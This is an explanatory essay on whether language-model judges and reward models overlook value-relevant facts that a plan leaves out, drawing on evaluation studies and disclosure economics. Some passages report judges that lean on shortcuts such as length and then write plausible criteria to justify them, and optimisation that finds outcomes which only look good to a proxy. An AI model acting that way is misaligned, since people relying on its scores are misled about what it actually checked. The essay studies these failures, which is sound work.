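# Do language-model evaluators ignore value-relevant variables that their inputs leave out?

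## What is a language-model evaluator, and what would it mean for one to ignore a variable?

A language-model evaluator is a language model used to score or compare plans or answers. (A language model, such as a chatbot, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text.) According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator receives the item to evaluate, alone or beside its rivals, along with the criteria to apply and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, ranking or label, sometimes with an explanation or advice on improving the item. Researchers use the results to measure other models. Developers also use them for selection, which means using search or training to choose the plans that the evaluator scores highest among many candidates.

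Any plan leaves things out, and some of those things affect whether it is a good plan. In measurement theory, a measure has content validity when it captures all relevant aspects of what it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that early work on language-model judges mostly checked whether the judges' scores correlate with human scores, rather than content validity. A judge can pass that check and still miss whatever the human graders missed.

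### How text becomes a score

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model whose prompt tells it to evaluate something. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and asks it to reason step by step, then give an integer rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A pairwise version shows the model two responses and asks which is better. Judges can be set up in many ways. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) varied the rating scale, the detail of the instructions and, on one task, how much the model reasons internally before its verdict. The instructions ranged from a bare task statement to a long prompt with guidance for each anchor point of the scale. However it is set up, the judge can use only the text, the prompt and what the model learned in training.

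A reward model is a language model that developers train further on human comparisons so that it outputs a single score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define it as a function R from texts to real numbers. In the usual recipe people look at two answers to the same prompt p and pick the better one. Training then adjusts R to make the following quantity small, averaged over all the comparisons:

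−log σ( R(p, preferred answer) − R(p, rejected answer) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry objective, and it depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to both scores doesn't change it, and neither does a feature that contributes the same amount to both.

The reward model starts, however, as a language model with tendencies of its own, and these can survive the training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model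 to variants of "Freedom", a difference that the preference data alone cannot explain.

Some evaluators write before they score. The trained ones are called generative reward models, and for our purposes they are judges with extra training. Many of them use enumeration, which means listing the considerations or facts that should be present and then checking the text against that list. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes how scoring works for a judge with a fixed list. The judge answers true or false to whether the text meets each criterion, and the text earns that criterion's weight w for true and 0 for false. A consideration that is not on the list does not affect the score.

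An evaluator's judgments therefore depend a good deal on its list of criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) compared lists written by models with lists that human experts wrote from the instruction alone, without seeing the answers. Five methods of generating criteria recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human ones. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the answer that people preferred in 58 percent of pairs when using its own criteria and in 85 percent when using the human criteria. The benchmark is deliberately hard, favouring pairs in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, so these figures should not be taken as typical of everyday grading.

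In a newer design, described in *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge derives its criteria from the two answers it is comparing. It first lists the differences between them and sorts these into material and immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, checks each answer against them, and decides. Chen and colleagues warn that when training rewards only the correct verdict, a judge tends to rely on a shortcut such as length and then generate plausible criteria to justify it. They therefore also reward differences that match verified reference evidence. The method is still limited because a fact omitted from both answers is not a difference between them.

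### Approval on reflection

Whether an evaluator has ignored something depends on the standard it is meant to apply. A value-relevant variable is a feature of an outcome that makes it better or worse by that standard. Suppose an evaluator is meant to predict whether a hurried official will approve a plan. If the official would never think to ask about groundwater, the evaluator is right to give it no weight.

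Several proposals give the model a harder task, predicting what people would approve of if they knew more and had time to reflect. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, proposed doing this for everyone at once. *Position* (2026) summarizes the target as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. Oleg Trott's post *Alignment* gives a language model a one-person version as a plain-language goal, which is to do what a named person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted you to do".

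One commenter on *Alignment* objects to the proposal, arguing that a model trained only to continue text will produce whatever would plausibly follow the prompt on the internet, which may not be what the person would want on reflection. Others doubt that reflection leads to a definite answer, since people's conclusions may depend on the order in which they encounter arguments, and even on their mood at the time. *Position* argues that no one can apply the standard without first solving the whole problem of extrapolation.

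If we accept the proposal anyway, the evaluator has to predict the approval of people who know more than what is in the plan. To do that, it has to supply what the plan leaves out, much as the person at the refrigerator supplied the fact about the juice. The evaluator then can't be excused for ignoring a variable just because the plan doesn't mention it.

### Two kinds of absence

Suppose a plan to raise a valley's farm output with new irrigation lists the crops, costs, acreage and expected harvest but doesn't mention groundwater. If the new fields draw on wells, the aquifer may run down within a generation. Saying that an evaluator "ignores" groundwater here could mean either of two things.

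A value-relevant variable is unstated if the text under evaluation does not give its value. A variable is unvaried if it was the same in both options of every comparison the evaluator was trained on.

A variable can be unstated in an input without having been unvaried in training, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a reward model might learn from thousands of comparisons between water projects, in many of which one project drained an aquifer, the other did not, and people chose the second. Because groundwater varied in those comparisons, the model may well have learned to give lower scores to projects that deplete it. If the model then reads the valley plan, which doesn't mention groundwater, the variable is unstated even though it varied in training.

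Zhang and colleagues report a real example. A user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years but gave no interest rate. One answer asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3 percent and calculated the result. Under the human criteria, an answer had to point out that the rate was missing. The model's own criteria were about the arithmetic, and the judge preferred the answer that assumed a rate. This is hard to attribute to a lack of interest rates in the judge's training, since the rate was missing from the question itself.

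A variable can also be unvaried without being unstated. In a reversed version of the valley case, the planners add an annex reporting that the water table will fall two metres a year, but the reward model that reads it learned only from comparisons between rain-fed farms, none of which used an aquifer. The input states the variable's value, but no training comparison showed how much a falling water table should lower a plan's score.

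The standard illustration is the video game CoinRun, in which the player must collect a coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts that the coin is always on the right in training, and that agents can learn "run to the right" instead of "get the coin". The coin was in plain view, but its position never changed, so nothing in training distinguished the two goals. The example shows how the ambiguity arises, but it does not measure anything about evaluators, because CoinRun agents play the game rather than grade.

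The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Adding a sentence about the aquifer fixes only the first absence, and adding new comparisons fixes only the second. The distinction is easier to apply to reward models than to prompted judges. A reward model has a definite set of training comparisons, which outsiders can inspect if the developer publishes it. A prompted judge has usually been through several rounds of training on human feedback, and outsiders seldom know what varied in them.

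### From a variable to a verdict

For groundwater to affect the verdict on the valley plan as it should, four things have to go right.

1. The evaluator imputes it. Imputation is the evaluator's own estimate of an unstated variable from the rest of the text: a dry valley, thirsty crops and no river in the budget suggest wells.
2. The evaluator mentions it, that is, names it in its written reasoning or rationale. A reward model that outputs only a number skips this step, and its score may still depend on the variable.
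3. The evaluator gives it weight. Weight is how much the score changes when one variable changes and everything else is held fixed.
4. The weight is the right one by the standard the evaluator is meant to apply.

Suppose that, by the right standard, the extra harvest is worth 10 points, losing the aquifer subtracts 40, and a plan like this one has a 50% chance of causing that loss. The plan should therefore score 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −10. An evaluator that never considers groundwater scores it 10. A second evaluator estimates the risk correctly and discusses it well, so someone who read only its reasoning would think it had evaluated the plan properly. But it subtracts only 8 points for losing the aquifer, so it scores the plan 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 and recommends it.

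An evaluator's success at one step is therefore not evidence that it will succeed at the next, and experiments have found judges failing at each transition. Even a complaint about a text is weak evidence that the judge has noticed the relevant fact. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges answers that relied on superseded internet standards. In a pilot where Google's Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for 11.

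An evaluator can also mention a variable without giving it the right weight in its decision. In one of the coding cases that Zhang and colleagues describe, the judge had a human-written list that required a complete replacement for a piece of code. It wrote that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B for its better explanation. In another case, a user wanted a real American football quarterback in a screenplay. The judge noted that both answers failed on the quarterback, then chose between them by counting satisfied items, which gave this essential requirement some weight but no more than any other. These are single cases, so they show that the failure occurs but not how often.

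Measuring how much weight an evaluator gives a variable requires an experiment that varies it independently of the others. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote life stories and independently randomized several attributes, including income, age at death and hardship at work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans then chose between the same pairs of lives. Because of the randomization, the choices can be used to estimate how much income the model and the people would each give up for a longer life. For longevity and hardship at work, the model's valuations were within 50 percent of the human ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. They estimate that the model picked the life the majority preferred in 86 to 92 percent of pairs.

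That is good evidence on the third and fourth steps, for a limited class of variables. Every story gave the income and the age at death, so the model didn't have to impute either. For hardship, one story in a pair had a sentence about it and the other had none, so the experiment measures the effect of stating a hardship compared with saying nothing. The standard was what people chose in a survey, with a median of about two minutes per choice, which is quite different from approval after informed reflection.

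### The worry and the reply

The worry is that a score can depend only on what is in the text and what the evaluator learned to count in training. If a plan omits groundwater, the text contains nothing definite about it for the score to reflect. If groundwater never distinguished a better option from a worse one in training, any weight it has is an accident of how the model generalizes. Selecting for high scores makes the problem worse, because it tends to push variables that have no weight in the score to extremes.

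The reply is that a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about wells, aquifers and failed irrigation schemes, so the word "irrigation" is evidence about groundwater even if no comparison ever varied groundwater. If the model reasons before it scores, it can bring up groundwater without a prompt and lower the plan's score, as a competent human reviewer would. On this view, current models already tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person does, without having been given a complete list of what matters.

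## Can a score depend on something the plan never states?

An evaluator that only reads a plan computes its score from the text. Write x for the text, u for an unstated variable such as the state of the valley's groundwater in twenty years, and S(x) for the score. Suppose one valley has a deep aquifer and another a nearly empty one, and the planners in both submit the same document. Both plans get the same score however capable the evaluator is, because u does not enter into S. (A judge that reasons with some randomness may score two readings differently, but the difference has nothing to do with the water.)

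In a real case from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the cost, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but flagged it when also shown the passages. The same answer would have been correct if the passages had contained no price, so reading it carefully could not have exposed the error. By the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, no processing of an input can recover a distinction that the input does not carry.

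Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the missing material matters. They ran three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on claims that people had checked against source documents. The judges' balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.565–0.587 without the documents to 0.775–0.795 with them. The judges still beat guessing a little without the documents, presumably because of general knowledge about the world. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory failed, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory.

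An evaluator can't distinguish between worlds that fit the same text, but it can still lower a plan's score if clues in the text, such as crops that need a lot of water in a dry valley, make it more likely that the wells will fail.

### The best score available

Let V(x, u) be the value of the plan when the unstated variable takes the value u. The best that a reader of x alone can do is to score the expected value:

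E[V(x, u) | x] = the sum, over the possible values of u, of P(u | x) × V(x, u)

Approving the plans with a positive expected value given the text, and rejecting the rest, yields more on average than any other rule that uses only the text. All the information about the unstated variable u in that expected value comes from P(u | x), the evaluator's imputation.

Suppose the irrigation plan is worth +20 if the groundwater holds and −80 if it collapses, and rejecting the plan is worth 0. If plans with this text have a 10% chance of collapse, the expected value is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = +10, so the evaluator correctly passes them all, even though about ten in every hundred ruin their aquifer. At a 30% chance, the expected value is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 80 = −10, so the evaluator correctly rejects them all, including the seventy in a hundred that would have worked.

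An evaluator can err by getting the probability wrong. If it puts the risk at 10% when the true risk is 30%, it approves plans that lose 10 points each on average. Another error, which is easier to overlook, is to assume the most likely value of u and treat it as if the plan had stated it. The groundwater will most likely hold whether the risk is 10% or 30%, so an evaluator that does this scores the plan +20 in both cases.

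Language models do make this error. In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, whether patients met the threshold of a clinical scoring system. One such system, for stroke risk, gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. Two points mean high risk, so a patient with a previous stroke is at high risk whatever else the description omits. But if the description reports hypertension, omits diabetes and rules out the other items, the patient could score one or two, and the verdict depends on diabetes. In general, the verdict is open when S_min < T ≤ S_max, where S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals that fit the description and T is the threshold. The correct answer is then "unable to determine".

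With complete descriptions, the models were right at least 93 percent of the time. When the description left the verdict open and the prompt asked only for a judgment, they were right between 11 and 64 percent of the time. Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on systems it could explain correctly, so ignorance of the rules did not cause the errors. They also examined 125 errors that the models made when reasoning step by step, and in 102 of them the model assumed a plausible value for a missing item and drew a definite conclusion from it.

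A plan evaluator has more freedom than the models had in that test, because it may guess at an unstated variable as long as it considers the whole range of possible values. The reply to the worry is at least right that a score can depend on something the plan never states. The evaluator can impute the missing value, lower its score for uncertainty, or ask for the value.

### Penalties and questions

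Suppose the evaluator subtracts half a standard deviation from its estimate. In the 10% case, the standard deviation of the plan's value is 30, so the score falls from +10 to −5 and the plan fails. By itself, the penalty loses an average of 10 points per rejected plan, and the evaluator still cannot tell the good plans from the harmful ones. The penalty can be more useful if it changes what planners write, because a planner can avoid it by including a favourable forecast.

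Asking separates the plans directly. If the evaluator can get an accurate groundwater forecast before it decides, it approves the plan when the water will hold and rejects it otherwise. In the 10% case that is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18, compared with 10 without the forecast. The same sum for other risks gives this table:

| Chance of collapse | Expected value of the plan | Best result without asking | Result with a forecast | Gain from asking |
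|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +15 | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| 10% | +10 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 30% | −10 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 50% | −30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The gain is largest at 20%, where the evaluator has no reason to prefer approval to rejection. It shrinks if the forecast is unreliable. If the forecast is right 80% of the time for either outcome, the result in the 10% case is 12.8, so asking gains 2.8 points, compared with 8 for a perfect forecast. Asking is worthwhile only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking.

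An evaluator may need little additional information, and it doesn't always have to ask a person for it. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a judge given the most relevant 11 percent of the source found 98 percent as many errors as it did with the whole source. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes evaluators that gather evidence before they decide, for example by opening files or looking up a current drug dosage. It uses the term "closed-world limit" for the position of a judge that cannot do this and must rely on its prior beliefs. But no tool can retrieve the results of a groundwater survey that nobody has carried out.

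### Do language models ask?

Language models often don't flag missing information unless prompted to. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Yang and colleagues left necessary information out of prompts, and the models silently assumed a value and answered 41.1 percent of the time. More reasoning may not help. The same paper reports that *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them worse at declining unanswerable questions, by 24 percent on average. Noticing a gap is also a separate ability from acting on it, and *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores the two separately.

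Judges do better when the gap is obvious. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested models on 300 claims paired with evidence that belonged to other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters gave a definite verdict on 43 of them, and one with 27 billion did so on 21, so both declined to decide on most claims. A plan that omits groundwater is harder to judge because the rest of its evidence is present and relevant. It is more like the patient descriptions in ClinDet-Bench, which contained most of the information needed for a verdict.

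Telling a model that it may withhold judgment improves its accuracy on open cases but can reduce it on settled ones. When Watanabe and colleagues encouraged the models to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain, all eight did better on the open cases than with the plain prompt. Two did worse on cases that the description settled: Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from 81 to 62 percent, and DeepSeek-R1's from 80 to 72. The other six lost no accuracy on those cases. Across all the models and prompts, however, higher accuracy on open cases tended to go with lower accuracy on settled ones. Watanabe and colleagues take this to mean that the models adjust their general level of caution and do not work out which gaps matter. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) also reports that judges underuse verdicts such as "the evidence is mixed" even when their instructions provide for them.

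Asking also requires knowing what to ask for. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built puzzles in which a known number of facts was missing. In the logic puzzles, models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one less than 1 percent of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified the exact set of missing facts in more than 40 percent of the puzzles missing two, or in more than 20 percent of those missing three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. The models could solve the puzzles once they had all the values, so the hard part was finding the right questions. The models also chose their questions from a fixed list of variables, whereas the evaluator of an irrigation plan has no list that includes groundwater.

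Most research on asking questions concerns models that carry out tasks rather than judge them, but it shows that asking can help. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and gave models a tool for questioning the user. On one set of programming tasks, the tool raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 percentage points to 91 percent, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 79 percent on the same tasks without asking and gained nothing from the tool. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked questions in only 18 percent of trials but gained more per question than any other model did on any of the tasks.

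How often a model asks for information depends heavily on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. *AM-Bench* (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six versions with vague or missing goals, context or constraints. Across 20,160 runs, the rate of requests for information varied more between harnesses than between models. If the same is true of judging, the choice of harness affects whether an evaluator asks for information more than the choice of model does.

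### Silence as evidence

An evaluator that cannot ask questions can also treat the planner's choice to leave out the forecast as evidence. In 1981, two economists showed how much a reader can sometimes infer from such a choice.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the true number and may print it on the box, print something vaguer, or print nothing, but he may not lie. Suppose he prints "at least six apples". If the box held seven, he could have printed "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. If he prints nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, because he could have charged more by disclosing even one apple. Buyers therefore assume the worst that the label allows. The seller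 expects this, so he does best to print the true number.

Economists call this argument "unravelling" because it also works from the top down. The seller with the best goods discloses to avoid being taken for average. Buyers then know that the silent sellers do not have the best goods, so the second-best seller discloses too, and so on to the bottom. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a version for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. In the solution, the buyer shows what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

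In the valley, a sceptical evaluator would treat a plan that omits a groundwater forecast as if the forecast were bad. If every planner has a forecast and knows how the evaluator will react, those with good forecasts include them and pass, and the rest fail. In the 10% case, the evaluator gets its 18 points without asking any questions.

The argument requires that the author know u, be unable to lie about it, and be able to disclose it easily. The reader must know what the author could have disclosed, and both must agree on which values of u are good. Easy disclosure is the least fragile of these conditions, since modest difficulty does little damage. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure breaks down only if disclosing is so burdensome for some authors that they would rather have readers take them for the worst type.

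### Where the argument fails

The planner may not know. Milgrom notes that his proof assumes the buyer can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know". *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) started the literature on what happens when readers can't be sure what the author knows. Suppose that only half of 200 planners have a forecast and that each aquifer has a 10% risk of collapse. Of the 100 planners with a forecast, 90 have good news and include it, and 10 have bad news and leave it out. The other 100 have nothing to include, and 10 of their aquifers will collapse. That makes 110 plans without a forecast, of which 20, or about 18%, will end in collapse. The expected value of such a plan is +1.8, so all 110 pass, including the 10 whose planners left out bad news.

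Strict scepticism would be a mistake here, because rejecting all 110 plans gives the evaluator an average of 9 points per plan, compared with 10 if it approves everything. Scepticism scores better only when more than five planners in nine have a forecast. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) shows more generally that doubt about what the author knows rules out an equilibrium in which every author tells the whole truth. A language model that wrote the irrigation plan without considering groundwater is in the same position as a planner without a forecast.

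A pass mark weakens the argument even when every planner is informed. In Grossman's example each extra apple raises the price, but a plan that already passes gains nothing from a higher score. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies readers who have only a few possible responses, and finds that writers can then withhold information. In the 10% case, if no planner includes a forecast, every plan scores +10 and passes, so a planner with good news has no reason to add it. In the 30% case a plan without a forecast fails, so planners with good news have a strong reason to include one. Information is therefore easiest to withhold among plans that look good on average. An evaluator can prevent this by announcing in advance that it will reject any plan without a forecast, or by giving finer scores that planners care about.

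A planner can also lie. An evaluator that only reads the plan cannot check a claim such as "the water table will remain stable". Grossman notes that when buyers can't verify claims, sellers of good and bad products get the same price unless they can distinguish themselves some other way. He proposes warranties, which require only an outcome that both sides can observe later. If the irrigation contractor credibly promises to pay compensation worth 100 points should the aquifer collapse, the plan is worth +20 to the valley whether or not it does, and the evaluator no longer needs to know u. This works for wells that fail during the contract, but it helps less with an aquifer that runs dry in forty years, when the contractor may no longer exist.

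Planners also need to know what the evaluator will like. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out that the original results assume every author wants to move the reader's beliefs in the same direction. That is reasonable for groundwater, but less so for a plan that would move a village, which one evaluator might count as progress and another as a loss. The title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests that an author who is unsure of the audience's preferences may do best to say nothing.

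The most important failure for language-model evaluators is that they may never think of u. Grossman's buyer can see the box and notices that the label is missing. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, but even this buyer knows that there are others and assumes that they are no better than the worst one reported. An evaluator that never thinks of groundwater can't infer anything from a missing forecast or ask for one, so a planner who knows that the aquifer is failing loses nothing by leaving it out. General distrust wouldn't solve this, because every plan omits countless facts, nearly all of them harmless, and an evaluator that assumed the worst about each would reject every plan.

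## Do language models raise considerations that a description leaves out?

An evaluator has to consider groundwater before it can request a missing groundwater forecast, and people who trust language models as evaluators expect them to usually consider it.

### The argument from common sense

Writers on AI risk used to illustrate how hard it is to specify human values with stories about requests carried out too literally. In one, you wish for your mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps going until the room floods. The mother's health and the state of the floor are unstated variables that a sensible listener would have taken into account.

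One argument from 2023 is that language models have made this problem much easier. Part of the problem is to find a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. Writing one by hand looked close to hopeless because people value so many things. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, usually did what its users meant, and it could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person. It also gave its opinion when asked, so anyone could use its judgment, whereas a system that understood human values might still lie about them or keep silent. On this argument, people will soon be able to describe an outcome to a language model, ask whether it is good, and treat the answer as an adequate version of that function.

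A related claim is that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, can take a goal in plain English and apply the limits that any competent listener would assume. For example, someone who tells an agent to fill a cauldron should not have to add that the floor must stay dry. Developers of older systems had to turn a goal into a numerical reward, and the system could exploit whatever the reward left out, a problem known as reward misspecification.

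Critics answered that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. They had always expected a powerful AI to predict human judgements well, because false beliefs lead to mistakes that training can correct. A system with the wrong goals need not make such mistakes, so training does not correct its goals in the same way. Defenders accepted this and replied that they had only claimed progress on describing good outcomes. For an evaluator, the relevant gap is between what it knows and how it scores. It does not need to want the valley to prosper, but its knowledge of aquifers has to affect the score.

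Critics also pointed out that a model's opinion about what is good is still only a proxy for what is good. GPT-4 learned partly from people's ratings of its answers, which favours answers that look right to the raters. A system that searches hard for outcomes the model rates highly may find ones that only look good. One critic compared consulting GPT-4 with dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which would be as easy and solve as little. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger lacks the context of a decision and cannot keep up with a fast system, while a built-in language model has neither problem. Defenders of the original argument conceded that a human-level description of value might fail under extreme optimization, but they expected large numbers of well-behaved human-level AIs to help with that.

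Critics and defenders also disagreed about what success on ordinary cases proves. A model may give a sensible answer about how to get a woman in labour to hospital when the car has a flat tyre, but no useful answer about what a far more powerful AI should aim for. One critic proposed training a model only on pre-1990 text, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it would invent something like coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal to act on what humanity would want if it knew more. Defenders replied that the stories about the genie and the broom were ordinary cases too, so success on ordinary cases must be some evidence. They asked critics to name a judgement that people can make but models would still be unable to make in 2028.

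Both sides have a point about omissions. A model that mentions the aquifer under an irrigation scheme can draw on many published accounts of schemes that failed. The 1990 test requires an idea that nobody had yet published, and success at the first task is little evidence of success at the second. But plans leave out many familiar considerations, and an evaluator that reliably caught those would already be useful. The experiments matter more than the debate because everyday experience of GPT-4 could not settle how reliably models catch such omissions.

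### Asking people and models what is missing

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked language models and people the same questions about 12 short moral dilemmas from four published collections. One was the well-known case of Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he cannot afford. The six models, all from 2024 or early 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.

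For each dilemma, the respondent listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each one mattered and recommended an action. The final task was to say what other information might be relevant, which is a direct request for variables the dilemma leaves out.

The researchers also recruited 22 lay people to answer the dilemmas and kept the best human answer to each. Another 590 people then compared the answers two at a time and chose the better one on each of the five skills. Seven sources of answers make 21 possible pairs, and the researchers planned eight comparisons of each pair on each dilemma, or 2,016 in all. Kilov and colleagues turned the choices into a score for each source with a Bradley–Terry model, whose formula developers also use to train reward models.

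Four of the six models (DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash) did better than the lay answers at naming further information. Four models also did better at identifying the morally important features, three at judging their relative importance, one at giving reasons and one at reaching a clear conclusion. No model did significantly worse than the lay answers on any skill. But the margins were small. DeepSeek V3 had the largest lead on further information, with a coefficient of 0.22, which means an assessor would prefer its answer to the lay answer about 55 percent of the time.

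The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by matching each model's first answer against the best of four to six human answers, but other factors may have helped them. The published dilemmas and discussions of them may have been in the models' training data, and the assessors may have been responding partly to the models' writing style. The prompt also asked directly what else would be relevant, whereas a judge told to rate a plan from 1 to 10 gets no such reminder. The result therefore shows that models can name missing information when asked, but not how often they would do so unasked.

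### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

Published dilemmas also make the relevant considerations easier to spot. Kilov and colleagues explain that the writers of such dilemmas leave out nearly everything irrelevant, describe the rest with loaded verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and finish with a question that shows where the conflict is. A reader can assume that whatever the text mentions is relevant.

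The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 12 new scenarios developed from an unpublished collection of 351 stories. GPT-4o helped rewrite the candidates, and a specialist in moral philosophy picked the final set. The new scenarios avoid morally loaded words and scatter the important facts among trivial ones. In one, a volunteer named Ethan visits a home that may take in a rescue cat. It is a warm day, a train goes by and dogs are barking. Boxes and bags cover the floor, and three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and describes what he saw to his boss, who says not to tell anyone else. The question is what further action, if any, Ethan should take.

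The story never mentions neglect. A reader has to impute the possibility from the children's condition.

A new group of 22 lay people answered the questions, and this time professional philosophers did too. Another 586 people compared the answers. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the lay people at identifying the morally important features, and none did better. On further information, only Gemini 1.5 Flash still had an advantage. Each percentage in the table is the chance, calculated from the published coefficient, that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to the lay answer.

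| Model | Important features, published dilemmas | Important features, new scenarios | Further information, published dilemmas | Further information, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | better (58%) | no clear difference | better (54%) | no clear advantage |
| o1 | better (56%) | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear advantage |
| DeepSeek V3 | better (54%) | worse (47%) | better (55%) | no clear advantage |
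| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | better (53%) | worse (41%) | no clear difference | no clear advantage |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference | better (55%) | no clear advantage |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | worse (45%) | better (54%) | better |

Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse than people at identifying the important facts in the new scenarios, but better at naming what further information was needed. At least for this model, a good list of questions was therefore poor evidence that it had identified the important facts it was given.

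Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests overestimate the models because the models don't have to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. That is plausible, but the second experiment changed several things at once. The scenarios were new, so the models could not have memorized them. They also lacked loaded vocabulary and contained more irrelevant detail. The lay answers came from different people, so the baseline differed too. Any of these changes could account for part of the drop. GPT-4o was among the models that did not fall behind, and its role in rewriting the scenarios may have helped it.

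The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any skill, which surprised the researchers. Moral philosophers may be no better at these tasks, or the lay assessors who made all the comparisons may not value what a philosopher adds. The assessors' preferences are a reasonable measure of what ordinary readers find convincing, but a weaker measure of what people would approve of after informed reflection.

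Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at rating how important each feature was. These ratings are only self-reports, which the models gave by dividing 100 points among the features. The experiment did not change a feature to see whether the recommendation changed, so it measured which features the models mentioned, not how much those features affected their recommendations.

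The second experiment better indicates how a model would read a real plan. An irrigation plan contains many pages of costs, schedules and acreages, nearly all of them irrelevant to the aquifer, and its author decides what to emphasize.

### Are newer models less easily distracted?

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) viewed newer models more favourably in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They tested eight, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.20, on 1,000 dilemmas. Human answers are expensive to collect on that scale, and the researchers feared that many online respondents now use AI to write theirs. They also rejected using a language model as the grader, because that would mean assuming the grader already had the ability they were testing.

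The researchers measured stability instead. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a dilemma, then listed them again after the researchers had added irrelevant material. This was either a short emotional or neutral story before the dilemma, extra details within it, or an unrelated conversation earlier in the chat. A model that can identify the relevant features should give much the same list both times.

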